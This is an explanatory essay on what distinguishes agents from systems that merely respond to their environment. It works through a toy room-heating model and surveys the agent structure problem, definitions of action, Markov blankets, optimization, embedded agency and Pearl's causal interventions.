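# How agents differ from systems that only respond to their environment

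## Agents, environments and four devices in a room

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of a widely used textbook (Russell and Norvig, 1995), defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as hands, motors or the text that a program prints. Many systems sense their surroundings without acting on them. A thermometer, for example, measures the temperature of a room but does not change it.

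A heating system changes a room's temperature, while a thermometer only measures it. This difference is obvious in everyday life but easier to miss in mathematics, because a model can describe exactly how two things change together without representing actions. Researchers who want to prove theorems about the insides of agents have to decide whether to include actions in their models, and that decision determines much of what their theorems can mean.

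### The agent structure problem

In August 2019 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the foundations of agency, asked on the forum LessWrong whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. LessWrong's index page *Agent-Structure Problem* now uses that name for the question of whether systems that behave like agents must also have an internal structure that makes them so. The question is too vague to answer as it stands, because it doesn't define agent-like behaviour or agent-like architecture.

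Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, discusses a sharper statement of the problem by Thomas Kwa, who had offered $5,000 for a proof. The proof would show that if a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states, it very likely contains a world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as the system grows larger or optimises harder. Wentworth defines a search process as a part that takes in a problem, from a fairly broad range of problems, and returns a plan that solves it. The world model is a part that takes in observations and that the search process can query. Almost all the information passing between these parts and the rest of the system must go through a narrow set of inputs and outputs. A proof that the system only behaves as if it had a model would not count.

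The word "robustly" is important, and Wentworth added it after a reader noticed that it was missing. A commenter under the post proposed a nuclear bomb and a pathogen as things that steer distant objects without planning. Another replied that a bomb does the same thing whatever its surroundings, and that a non-evolving pathogen stops working once immune systems adapt to it.

Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, adds a third component, a representation of values. On this account, the planning part finds candidate actions, the world model predicts what each would lead to, and the values determine which outcome to aim for. A system's behaviour should imply this structure if its presence changes what happens in its surroundings from what would have happened by default. The more specific the target the surroundings reach, the more agent-like the behaviour.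 Altair then imagines running every candidate system in every environment of some class, discarding the systems that score badly, and asking how much structure the remaining ones must have.

Two kinds of system can survive without having the structure of an agent. The first relies on a simple trick that works because the environments are too easy, such as keeping to the left wall, which always leads to the exit in a maze without loops. The second is a look-up table that lists an action for every possible sequence of observations. It can reproduce the behaviour of any agent but has no meaningful structure. Altair proposes to rule out such tables by capping the length of the system's description, because a table grows exponentially with time. Russell and Norvig estimate that a table for chess alone would need about 35 to the power of 100 entries. A disproof would be as welcome as a proof, but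 Altair admits that the idea is not yet a conjecture because its central terms still lack definitions.

A theorem that answered the question would be a selection theorem. Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, uses the term for any result about which kinds of agent a process such as natural selection, machine learning or market competition will favour across a broad class of environments. Specifying a kind of agent means stating its main parts, their inputs and outputs, and how this abstract description relates to the physical system. The best-known selection theorems are the coherence theorems, which show that any betting strategy not dominated by another is equivalent to maximising expected utility. Wentworth notes that a selection theorem typically assumes part of the specification, often implicitly, and derives the rest. The coherence theorems assume the inputs and outputs, since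 the agent interacts with its environment only through bets that the theorist has specified in advance.

A theorist's assumptions about outputs therefore matter. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that an agent which does nearly as well as possible, on average, over a suitable family of tasks must carry predictive information about its environment. In the simplest version of the proof, Nayebi assumes that there are at least two actions and that, in some state, two of them lead to different probabilities for what happens next. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an observer who initially knows nothing about an environment with n states and m actions. Learning which policy (a choice of action for each state) is optimal gives the observer n log m bits of information about the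 environment. With a single action, log m is zero, so the policy reveals nothing.

According to the internal model principle, a theorem from control theory, a controller that keeps a system in good states contains a model of its environment. This sounds like half of the theorem that Garrabrant's question calls for. But Harwood (2025), in *Seven ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle*, points out that the theorem's conditions can hold even when the controller has no effect on the environment, so the theorem cannot explain what is special about controlling.

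### States, actions and closed loops

The state of a system is everything about it at a given moment that bears on what it does next, and an update rule gives the next state from the present one. A closed system is a set of states X together with one update rule f from X to X, and nothing else. If x is the present state and x' the next, then

x' = f(x),

and whoever knows the first state and the rule can work out the whole future. A clock with two states, 0 and 1, and the rule x' = 1 − x is a closed system. It goes 0, 1, 0, 1 for ever.

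An environment that something can act on needs a rule with a second slot. Let e be the state of the environment and m the state of the system that faces it. One step then has four parts:

- the environment gives off an observation, o = h(e);
- the system updates its state, m' = g(m, o);
- the system puts out an action, a = k(m');
- the environment updates its state, e' = f(e, a).

Apart from the notation, this is Altair's setting, and reinforcement learning and control theory use much the same one. The action channel enters through the second argument of f, where the environment's update rule takes one of the system's several possible outputs as input.

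The interface consists of the available actions and observations. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define it as a pair of finite sets, A for actions and O for observations. Each set must have at least two members, because a heater with only one setting can't make a difference to anything, and an instrument that always shows the same reading carries no information. They define an agent without mentioning any inner state, as a function that takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. An environment is the same sort of function with the two sets exchanged. Swapping A and O therefore turns every agent into an environment and vice versa, so the mathematics alone doesn't determine which side should be called the agent.

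When each side's output is the other's input, the two form a closed loop. Substituting the four lines into one another gives a single rule for the pair:

(e, m) → ( f(e, k(g(m, h(e)))), g(m, h(e)) ).

The running pair is again a closed system, so Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, treat it as a channel with no inputs. The letters a and o now appear only in intermediate steps of the calculation, not in the formula itself. Someone given the combined rule as a list of states and successors has no reason to suspect that they were ever there. This is why Harwood complains that one can write any dynamics as a joint rule of this kind, including dynamics in which the two halves never interact.

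### The room

A small example makes all of this easy to check by hand. A room has a temperature T, which is a whole number from 0 to 4, and a heater with a setting a, which is 0 (off) or 1 (on). The room's update rule is

T' = T − 1 + 2a,

except that the temperature never leaves the range, so that −1 counts as 0 and 5 counts as 4. With the heater off the room loses a degree at each step, and with the heater on it gains one. The observation is the temperature itself. The room starts at T = 2, and each of four devices gets a turn in it alone, starting from m = 0.

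- The thermostat goes into state 1 if T is 2 or less and into state 0 otherwise. Its state sets the heater.
- The timer follows m' = 1 − m and ignores the temperature. Its state sets the heater too, which therefore runs at every other step, beginning with the first.
- The thermometer copies the temperature, m' = T. The heater stays off.
- The wall clock follows m' = 1 − m, exactly like the timer. The heater stays off.

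When the room is at 2, the thermostat turns the heater on and the room warms to 3. At 3, the thermostat turns the heater off and the room cools back to 2, and the cycle repeats. The timer switches the heater on and off regardless of the temperature, and the room also alternates between 2 and 3. With the thermometer or the clock, the room cools from 2 to 1 to 0 and stays there.

Two questions sort the four: does the device's state depend on the room, and does its output change the room?

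| Device | Heater | Temperature | State depends on the room? | Output changes the room? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2, 3, 2, 3 | yes | yes |
| Timer | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2, 3, 2, 3 | no | yes |
| Thermometer | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | yes | no |
| Wall clock | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | no | no |

The thermostat and the timer have the same temperatures, heater settings and internal states at every step. Someone with a complete record of both runs could not tell which was which, though an open window would soon make them differ. The record is also misleading about dependence. The timer's state is 0 whenever the room is at 2 and 1 whenever it is at 3, but this match comes from the timer's effect on the room, since nothing in the room affects the timer. To answer the first question, one has to check whether changing o would change m' under the rule g.

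The timer uses what engineers call open-loop control. It works here because whoever set the timer knew how fast the room cools. Russell and Norvig make a similar point with a clock whose maker knew its owner would travel to Australia and built in a mechanism to move the hands on the right day. The clock would behave very well, but the intelligence would seem to belong to the maker.

The timer and the wall clock have the same states, update rule and starting point. They differ only in that the timer is wired to the heater, so inspecting their states can't show which of them acts on the room. The thermometer lets the room go cold, even though its state holds the most detailed record of the temperature of any of the four devices. That state can take five values and records the exact temperature one step late, while the thermostat's state records only whether the temperature was above 2.

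Abel and colleagues name two capacities close to the ones in the table. Empowerment is an agent's ability to influence what it will later observe, and plasticity is the extent to which its observations can influence its actions. They speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if it has at least some of both. Applied loosely, this criterion makes the thermostat the only agent in the room. Plasticity differs slightly from the capacity in the table, which concerns the effect of observations on inner states. The thermometer has no plasticity if only the heater setting counts as an output, but it has some if the number on its display counts too.

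Russell and Norvig use a broader notion of agent, under which one may see a clock as a degenerate agent whose observations are empty and whose action is to move its hands. They treat agenthood as a tool for analysing systems and draw no sharp line between agents and everything else. On that view the wall clock acts, but its action doesn't affect the heater.

### Two senses of "only responds"

Saying that a system only responds to its environment can mean two things. For the thermometer, it means that the system has no action channel, so its state depends on the room but does not affect the room's next state. Such a system is purely responsive. The thermostat does affect the room, so for it the claim has to mean that a fixed rule from inputs to outputs describes it completely and that talk of a goal adds nothing. A system best described this way is a device in the strict sense. Whether the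 thermostat is one is debatable. *COMP310 Chapter 2* (Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne, 2013), a set of lecture slides, lists it as an agent whose goal is to keep the room at temperature and whose actions are switching the heat on and off, but as an uninteresting one because its decisions are trivial.

The first complaint no longer applies if a wire connects the thermometer to the heater, so that a reading of 2 or less turns the heater on. The combined device then behaves exactly like the thermostat. The second complaint is harder to answer. A chess program without randomness also follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, though a very long one, so having a fixed rule cannot be what separates devices from agents.

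The thermostat lacks the structure that Altair describes. It has no model for predicting that heating at 2 leads to 3, and it does not compare alternatives. Its whole behaviour fits in a five-row look-up table: heat at 0, 1 and 2, and do not heat at 3 and 4. Yet if the aim is to keep the temperature at 2 or 3, no system could do better in this room, whatever the starting temperature. A system can therefore perform well in such a small environment without containing a model or a search process. A theorem that links behaviour to structure needs environments varied enough that a five-row table fails in some of them.

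## What makes an output an action

In the room model, the thermometer has no action channel because the model leaves its effects out. Real thermometers do affect the air. Suppose that this one shows the temperature in glowing digits built from small lit segments. A 1 needs two segments and a 0 needs six, so the display gives off more heat at some readings than at others. If s(m') is the number of lit segments and ε is the tiny warming from each, the room's rule with the heater off becomes

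T' = T − 1 + ε s(m'),

and the thermometer's state now enters the room's update rule. By the letter of the definition, that is an action channel. The earlier model had no room for it because it allowed only whole degrees.

A falling rock also affects its surroundings, by pushing air aside and pulling on the Earth. Every physical system has effects like these, so if every effect counted as an action, everything would be an agent. An account of agency therefore has to say which effects are actions. The display's warmth and the rock's fall are good test cases because hardly anyone would call either an action, while the thermostat's switching of the heater is at least a candidate.

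### Where the energy comes from

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), an early text of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), defines an object's output as any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input as any outside event that modifies it. A display's warmth and a rock's push on the air are both outputs in this sense, so a narrower criterion is needed, and the paper uses the source of the output's energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself is the source of that energy. The object may have stored the energy from an earlier input, but the input must not power the output directly. Behaviour is passive if all the energy comes from the immediate input, as with a thrown object, or if the object only controls energy that stays outside it throughout, as a soaring bird does.

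Rosenblueth and colleagues divide active behaviour into random and purposeful. Behaviour is purposeful if one may interpret it as aiming at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object has a definite relation in time or space to something else. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful, but a clock, though orderly, is not, because its hands don't move towards a final condition. The researchers concede that "may interpret" is vague, but they keep the concept because they find it useful.

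On this account, a mercury thermometer is passive because the room supplies the heat that moves the mercury. A battery-powered display is active, so only the test of purpose can exclude it. A thrown rock is the account's own example of a passive object. A rock that was carried up a cliff last year and falls today is harder to classify, because it seems to release stored energy. In physics, that energy belongs to the rock and the Earth together, so the classification depends on where one draws the object's boundary.

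The same difficulty is worse with the thermostat. The heater supplies the energy that warms the room and the thermostat only controls it, so the energy test classes the thermostat as passive for the same reason as the soaring bird. If the system also includes the heater and the fuel tank, the same switching counts as active. An energy test seems unsuited to a device whose only function is control.

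### Changing the terms of an interaction

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, use a similar bird to argue against the energy test. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and corrects its course with slight wing movements, and flying to a target this way is surely something the bird does. They also doubt that actions could be identified by statistics alone, by looking for changes in the system that reliably precede changes in the environment. A person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it interact with the air and gravity in almost the same way, except for a split second at the edge. Without a large sample of nearly identical jumps, a statistical test would probably not distinguish the dive from the fall.

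Their own proposal is interactional asymmetry. A system S and its environment E affect each other according to

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E),

where the left-hand sides are rates of change and Q is the set of conditions under which the two interact. So far everything is symmetrical. The asymmetry comes from one more line,

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q.

In an action, the system's own state changes, for some period, some of the conditions under which it interacts with its environment (its coupling). When a diver jumps off an edge, the diver's leg muscles cause the change from standing on solid ground to free fall. The same movement a few metres back from the edge would only be a hop, so an action also depends on conditions that the system does not control. A system has interactional asymmetry if it can change its coupling in this way at least some of the time, while the environment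 typically does not.

This seems to fit the thermostat, which turns the room from a place that cools into one that warms, but the heater and the display's warmth enter the room's rule in the same form, as 2a and ε s(m'), and differ only in size. Anyone who calls the heater setting a condition of the interaction, and the display's warmth merely part of it, is imposing a distinction that the rule does not contain. Barandiaran and colleagues, who admit that their account of modulation is incomplete, maintain that one cannot always rewrite such conditions as ordinary variables, citing the diver's relation to the cliff edge. In a model with finitely many states, however, one can always add p to the state of the environment, and the line for Δp then describes an ordinary action channel.

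Their other two conditions, individuality and normativity, do most of the excluding. Individuality requires a system to set itself apart from its surroundings without an observer's help. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer, who is also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. Normativity requires that the system's interactions can succeed or fail by a standard that arises from the system itself. The authors apply all three conditions to five cases:

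| Case | Individual? | Active source of the interaction? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes | no |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards nutrients | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In the full definition, an agent is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one of the others, supports at least one of the others, and would tend to run down in isolation. The network must also change its coupling with the environment in ways that help keep some of its processes going. The rock and the thermometer don't meet this definition because their parts last without one another. The thermostat doesn't meet it either, because its norm comes from whoever set the dial. The definition doesn't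 restrict agency to living things, and Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still holds that self-sustaining organisation replaces mere events with actions and laws with norms.

For the agent structure problem, the drawback of this approach is that it builds a particular internal organisation into the meaning of "agent". According to the paper, applying the definition requires looking inside the system. A selection theorem that started from this definition would assume much of what it was meant to prove.

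### Finding actions inside a lawful process

If the laws of physics determine everything that happens, it is hard to see how anything in the universe could make something happen. In the doctoral thesis *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) starts from this puzzle and asks what distinguishes the regions of a lawful universe that contain agents. Biehl represents such universes as finite multivariate Markov chains, which are sets of variables that change step by step, with probabilities that depend only on their present values. These include cellular automata such as the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours.

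The usual model of an agent, the perception-action loop, assigns some variables to the agent and others to the environment in advance, as does Altair's setting. Biehl finds this too restrictive. No fixed set of variables corresponds to a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid in the Game of Life, because it occupies different cells at different times, and those cells might never contain a glider if the grid started differently.

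Biehl therefore begins with patterns that extend over both space and time, and treats a pattern as an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. For every way of dividing the pattern into parts, Biehl compares the probability of the whole pattern with the probability it would have if those parts occurred independently, then takes the lowest result. Suppose two cells are each on half the time. If they always switch together, the pattern "both on" has probability 1/2, twice the 1/4 that independence would give. If they are independent, the ratio is 1 and they do not form an entity. Biehl then defines actions and perceptions for any set of entities and shows that these definitions generalise the ones for the perception-action loop.

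By this measure, rocks and thermometers are plausibly entities. Biehl mentions soap bubbles as entities that are not agents. A definition of goals might exclude all of these as agents, but the thesis doesn't include one, so it cannot yet distinguish a bacterium from a soap bubble. The measure also takes a lot of computation. Biehl's worked examples have only two variables, and large systems would need drastic approximations.

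### Sensory and active states

Another attempt to distinguish action from mere effect comes from work on the free energy principle, which began in neuroscience and now describes many kinds of system as if they were drawing inferences about their surroundings. This work uses the Markov blanket, a set of states that statistically separates a system's inside from its outside. Once the blanket's states are known, the inside gives no further information about the outside. Friston (2019), in *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, divides the blanket into sensory states, which influence the inside but are not influenced by it, and active states, which influence the outside but are not influenced by it.

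Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, express the split in four equations. Let η stand for the external states, s for the sensory, a for the active and μ for the internal ones. Leaving out random noise, the equations are

dη/dt = f_η(η, s, a)

ds/dt = f_s(η, s, a)

da/dt = f_a(s, a, μ)

dμ/dt = f_μ(s, a, μ).

The brackets list everything that can directly affect each group. The internal states do not appear in the rules for η and s, and the external states do not appear in the rules for a and μ. An active state is therefore a part of the boundary that the inside can change directly and the outside cannot. The definition does not depend on energy, norms or the size of the effect.

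A system with such a boundary is a "particle" if its most likely internal path, given the history of the boundary, encodes a probability distribution over what is happening outside. Friston and colleagues distinguish active particles, which have active states, from inert particles, which have none. Nobody can check whether an inert particle draws inferences, because its internal states don't affect anything an outsider could measure. Their example is the interior of a black hole. A conservative particle is an active particle whose own random noise is negligible, and it behaves much like a thermostat. A strange particle is a conservative particle whose active states don't directly affect its internal states. It can register its own actions only through their effects on its senses, and its internal states come to encode beliefs about those actions as well as about the world. Friston and colleagues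 attribute apparent agency to strange particles.

The thermometer with the glowing display probably counts as an active particle. Its circuit controls the segments, the air has no direct effect on how many are lit, and the display slightly warms the room. The rock also counts if its surface is treated as two thin layers and its core's temperature encodes enough about the outside. As a single layer, the surface touches both the core and the air, so it fits neither half of the boundary. With two layers, the outer one exchanges heat with the air, the inner one exchanges heat with the core, and they exchange heat with each other. The outer layer then meets the conditions for a sensory state and the inner layer meets those for an active state, even though the inner layer never touches the air.

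Biehl, Pollock and Kanai had already proved a similar result about an earlier version of the theory in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020). That version assumes that certain circulating flows do not couple the groups of states. Together with the missing influences in the four equations, this assumption forces the groups into a chain of external, sensory, active and internal states, in that order. Sensory states then do not directly affect internal states, and active states do not directly affect external ones. Biehl and colleagues question whether the labels "sensory" and "active" still mean anything in such a system.

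*Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), a reply from the theory's defenders, uses such a chain to illustrate a bacillus, treating the cell membrane as sensory and the protein filaments beneath it as active. This makes biological sense, because muscles, glands and filaments carry out much of an organism's action and, as *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) notes, lie beneath its sensory surfaces. The filaments affect the outside world by moving the membrane. But the diagram fits the two layers of rock equally well, so the equations cannot explain why the filaments act and the rock does not.

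Critics have also asked whether the boundary exists as often as the theory needs. Biehl and colleagues show by counterexample that two definitions of the blanket do not imply each other. One defines it by missing influences, the other by statistical independence in the long run. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examine simple, weakly coupled linear systems with noise. They find that correlations travel around the loop of perception and action and get past the boundary. The theory's conditions hold only in a narrow range of cases, which lack the asymmetries between perception and action that living things normally have.

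The equations of Friston and colleagues avoid part of this trouble by dropping the assumption of a steady state and conditioning on the boundary's whole history, where earlier versions used only its present state. Given that history and independent noise, no equation links the inside to the outside, so the separation holds. But this change doesn't make an active state any more like an action.

### Optimization without an optimizer

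One might instead define agent-like behaviour without referring to outputs. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as a physically closed system that tends to move from any configuration in a broad set, its basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, even if disturbed along the way. This definition needs only the closed system's rule, x' = f(x), and doesn't require separate parts that optimize and are optimized.

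One of Flint's examples of an optimizing system is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess mid-run, the program still arrives at the same answer. A ball in a valley is another example, since it rolls to the bottom from wherever it starts. A tree is also one, because it can grow back after being cut at the trunk, though no particular part of it does the optimizing. A satellite is not an optimizing system, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. A rock on a beach isn't one either. It remains a rock, but the set of states it ends up in (its target set) is no smaller than the set it can start from (its basin).

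The definition successfully separates two of the devices in the room, the thermostat and the timer, without referring to outputs, even though their records are identical when nothing disturbs the room. The thermostat and the room together have ten possible states (five temperatures times two device states), and from every one of them they settle into the cycle between 2 and 3 degrees within three steps. With the timer, the effect of a single disturbance is permanent. If someone warms the room from 3 to 4 degrees, it alternates between 3 and 4 from then on.

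The thermometer and the room also count as an optimizing system, which is a less welcome result. In the original model, they have 25 possible states, all of which lead to the one where the temperature and the reading are both 0. This target is 1 state in 25, compared with 2 in 10 for the thermostat, yet the thermometer contributes nothing, since the room cools by itself. A rock that falls into a valley forms an optimizing system with the valley, too. *Defining optimization*, which discusses several such definitions, tends to accept this consequence and treats simple attractors as optimizers, though boring ones.

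Flint treats the differences as matters of degree. A robot pushing a ball to the bottom of a valley can overcome barriers that would stop a ball rolling under gravity, so the system withstands more kinds of disturbance. The robot is also distinguishable from the ball, and a tiny change to its memory gives the system a different target. The thermostat shares this last property, since lowering its threshold by a degree lowers the room's temperature cycle by a degree, whereas no comparable adjustment to the thermometer would change the temperature the room reaches.

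These refinements restore the line between the two parts wherever it is useful. The agent structure problem depends on that line, because Altair's proposal involves running each candidate system in many environments. This requires disconnecting the candidate from one environment and connecting it to another, and the points of connection are an interface. A tree may have nothing to disconnect, so it isn't clear what the question would mean for a tree.

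### Agents inside their environments

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that real agents have no clearly defined points of connection to their environment. They contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through a screen and affects only through a controller, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures. Emmy is part of the world she wants to change. She is smaller than that world, made of the same materials and able to alter herself. Her inputs and outputs are also not well defined. If a second robot has the same program and experiences as Emmy, one decision by that program moves both robots, and whether Emmy controls one body or two depends on how she draws the boundary around herself.

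Without a function from actions to outcomes, even an easy choice can go wrong. Suppose an agent can take five dollars or ten and wants as much money as possible. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the five, it assigns zero probability to taking the ten. The usual formula for the expected gain from taking the ten divides by that probability, so the gain is undefined.

An agent that searches for proofs about its options can end up taking five dollars when it could have taken ten. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing". An agent that found a proof of P would take the five. P would then be true, the first half because the agent gets five dollars, and the second half because the agent doesn't take the ten and logic counts an if-statement with a false condition as true. The agent can therefore prove that a proof of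 P would make P true, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove P itself. Given enough time, it finds the proof and takes the five dollars.

This is a serious objection to any model that treats input and output channels as fixed, and to any agent that has to reason about itself in those terms. It has less force against a theorist who describes a system from outside. Someone studying a thermostat can work out what the room would do at 2 degrees with the heater on and with it off, even though the thermostat will always turn it on at that temperature. The five-and-ten problem makes sense only because there are two actions to compare. I think the objection shows that an interface is an idealisation that breaks down when an agent can be copied or can modify itself.

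### Does agency depend on a frame?

Boundaries have now caused trouble for the energy test, for the free energy equations and for Emmy. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the trouble is unavoidable, because nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a reference frame. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A system is an agent if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. These conditions come largely from Barandiaran and colleagues.
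2. The boundary depends on a choice. A stick may or may not belong to the person who holds it. The boundary of a learning program may enclose its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and quantities such as the best policy change with it.
3. The source of an action depends on which variables one puts into a causal model. With one plausible set of variables the model contains an agent, and with another it does not.
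4. Having a goal depends on what counts as a meaningful goal. A broken thermostat that always sets 20 degrees could have the goal of setting 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Some further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness to an observer, has to rule these out.
5. Adaptation depends on which changes count. A fixed rule from inputs to outputs adapts if any change of output will do, and does not adapt if only a change of the rule will do.
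6. Agency requires all four conditions, so it depends on all of these choices.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and say that they have neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof. Barandiaran and colleagues would reject the second premise, because they designed their condition of individuality to exclude boundaries that an observer draws. The premises are also only claims about "nearly all" systems or claims that certain cases exist, so even if they are true, some systems could be agents in every reasonable frame and others in none.

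One can also accept the whole argument and reply that people choose the frame but not the facts relative to it. For example, a train passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track, but someone who chooses the track as the frame can still get the passenger's speed wrong. Similarly, the thermometer has no action channel in a model that uses whole degrees but has one in a model that uses thousandths of a degree, and the update rule in each model determines which is the case. Some answers also stay the same when the frame changes. If the boundary encloses only the thermostat, the output is a switch setting, and if it also encloses the heater, the output is heat. The room's next temperature depends on the output in both cases, whereas the energy test gave opposite answers for the two boundaries.

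The reply is weaker for goals. Once someone has chosen a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, it may be a fact that the rock has none, but that conclusion depends almost entirely on the principle chosen. An action channel requires only a boundary and a set of variables, with no judgement about goals or adaptation, so having one takes much less than being an agent. The timer has an action channel, and so does the thermometer with the glowing display, though measures such as empowerment can still show how little difference the display makes.

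## Influence and intervention

A record of one run can't show whether a device has an action channel, because it doesn't include what would have happened at each moment under the other heater setting. The thermostat and the timer have identical records, although only the thermostat's state depends on the room. Describing the difference requires distinguishing four relations that people tend to group together when they talk about "affecting" things.

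Two variables are correlated if knowing one helps to predict the other. If the wall clock hangs in the timer's room, the clock's state is 1 whenever the heater is on and 0 whenever the heater is off, although no wire connects them. One variable influences another if it makes a difference in the other's update rule, as the heater setting does in the room's update rule. An intervention sets a variable from outside the model, for example when someone opens a window or switches the heater by hand. An option is a value that a chooser could still give to a variable. For example, on and off are both options for a person at the heater switch who has not decided yet.

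### Seeing and doing

The notation do(A = a), for an intervention that sets the variable A to the value a, comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect* (Pearl, 2009) explains the intervention as surgery on a set of equations, each of which describes a separate mechanism. The surgery replaces the equation that normally determines A with A = a and leaves the other equations unchanged. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the same definition and adds the soft intervention, which replaces the equation with a different function instead of a constant.

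The expression P(T' | A = a) is the probability of the next temperature T' among the steps at which the heater setting happens to be a. P(T' | do(A = a)) is its probability when something outside the model imposes the setting a, whatever the temperature. In Pearl's example, seeing wet grass makes it more likely that it rained, but wetting the grass with a hose does not, so P(rain | do(wet)) equals P(rain).

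The two expressions also differ in the thermostat's room. If someone picks a step at random from the undisturbed cycle, the room is equally likely to be at 2 or 3.

| What happens | Next temperature | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sees the heater on | 3 | 3 |
| Someone sees the heater off | 2 | 2 |
| Someone turns the heater on | 3 or 4, equally likely | 3.5 |
| Someone turns the heater off | 1 or 2, equally likely | 1.5 |

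Heating makes a difference of two degrees, as the term 2a in the room's rule implies, but in the record the difference appears to be only one degree. This is because the thermostat heats only when the room is at the cooler of its two temperatures. The wall clock in the timer's room has no effect on the temperature, but it appears to have one in the record because the clock's state 1 always goes with a next temperature of 3. Moving the clock's hand to 1 does not change the room's next temperature.

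Surgery requires knowing which equation belongs to which variable, and algebra can destroy that information. In Pearl's example, one part of a circuit doubles its input (Y = 2X) and the next adds one (Z = Y + 1). Setting Y to 0 gives Z = 1. The same constraints, written as X = Y/2 and Y = Z − 1, describe a different circuit, in which Y depends on Z. Setting Y to 0 in that circuit gives X = 0 and does not determine Z. Further rearrangement can produce two equations, neither of which is the equation for Y, so surgery has no equation to delete. The combined rule for an agent and its environment has the same problem, because substitution has removed the equation for a.

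Sometimes the same figures support opposite decisions. In an example from Pearl's *Simpson's Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will*, 20 of 40 patients who took a drug recovered, against 16 of 40 who did not. Yet among the men, 18 of 30 recovered with the drug and 7 of 10 without it, and among the women, 2 of 10 recovered with it and 9 of 30 without. If men were more inclined to take the drug, giving it to everyone rather than to no one would lower the recovery rate from 50% to 40%. If instead the two groups are patients with different blood pressure after treatment, and the drug works partly by changing blood pressure, the split between the groups is part of the drug's effect. The combined figures are then the right ones, and the drug raises the recovery rate from 40% to 50%. The numbers are the same in both cases, so no statistical test on them can distinguish the two.

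### Opening a window

An intervention can distinguish the thermostat from the timer. Suppose each runs undisturbed until the room temperature is 2 and the next step is a heating step. Someone then briefly opens a window, and the temperature drops to 1. In Pearl's notation, this is do(T = 1), applied once.

| Steps after the window opens | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature with the thermostat | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
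| Heater setting that follows | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Temperature with the timer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Heater setting that follows | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both devices heat at first, as they would have done anyway, which brings the room back to 2. The thermostat then heats again and returns the room to its old cycle between 2 and 3. The timer switches off on schedule, so the room stays a degree lower than before, alternating between 1 and 2, until something else disturbs it.

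Opening the window tests whether the room influences the device. To test whether the device influences the room, one has to change the device's state and watch the temperature. Changing the timer's state from 0 to 1 just before it updates turns a heating step into a cooling one. The same change to the wall clock has no effect on the room. Each test needs only one disturbance, whereas watching more undisturbed cycles would add no evidence about either influence.

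A gust of wind that opens the window is as much an intervention as a person opening it on purpose, as long as the gust comes from outside the model and doesn't depend on the temperature or the device. If the model also described the weather, the gust would be another influence within it.

### What a closed system lacks

The parts of a closed deterministic system can influence each other. In a system made up of a thermostat and a room, the heater depends on the temperature, and the next temperature depends on the heater. But the system's rule does not describe a window, and it allows only one next state from each state. An intervention requires someone to restart the system from a state it would not have reached, or to replace part of its rule.

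A restart is enough to model the disturbance from the window, because temperature is part of the state and the run after the disturbance is the same as the run that starts at T = 1. A restart cannot model switching the heater off at 2 degrees. The thermostat always heats at that temperature, whatever its previous state, so none of the ten possible states of the thermostat and the room leads to the heater being off. Finding the effect of do(A = 0) at 2 degrees therefore requires replacing the thermostat's rule with another. For the timer, a restart would be enough, because its earlier state alone decides the next setting.

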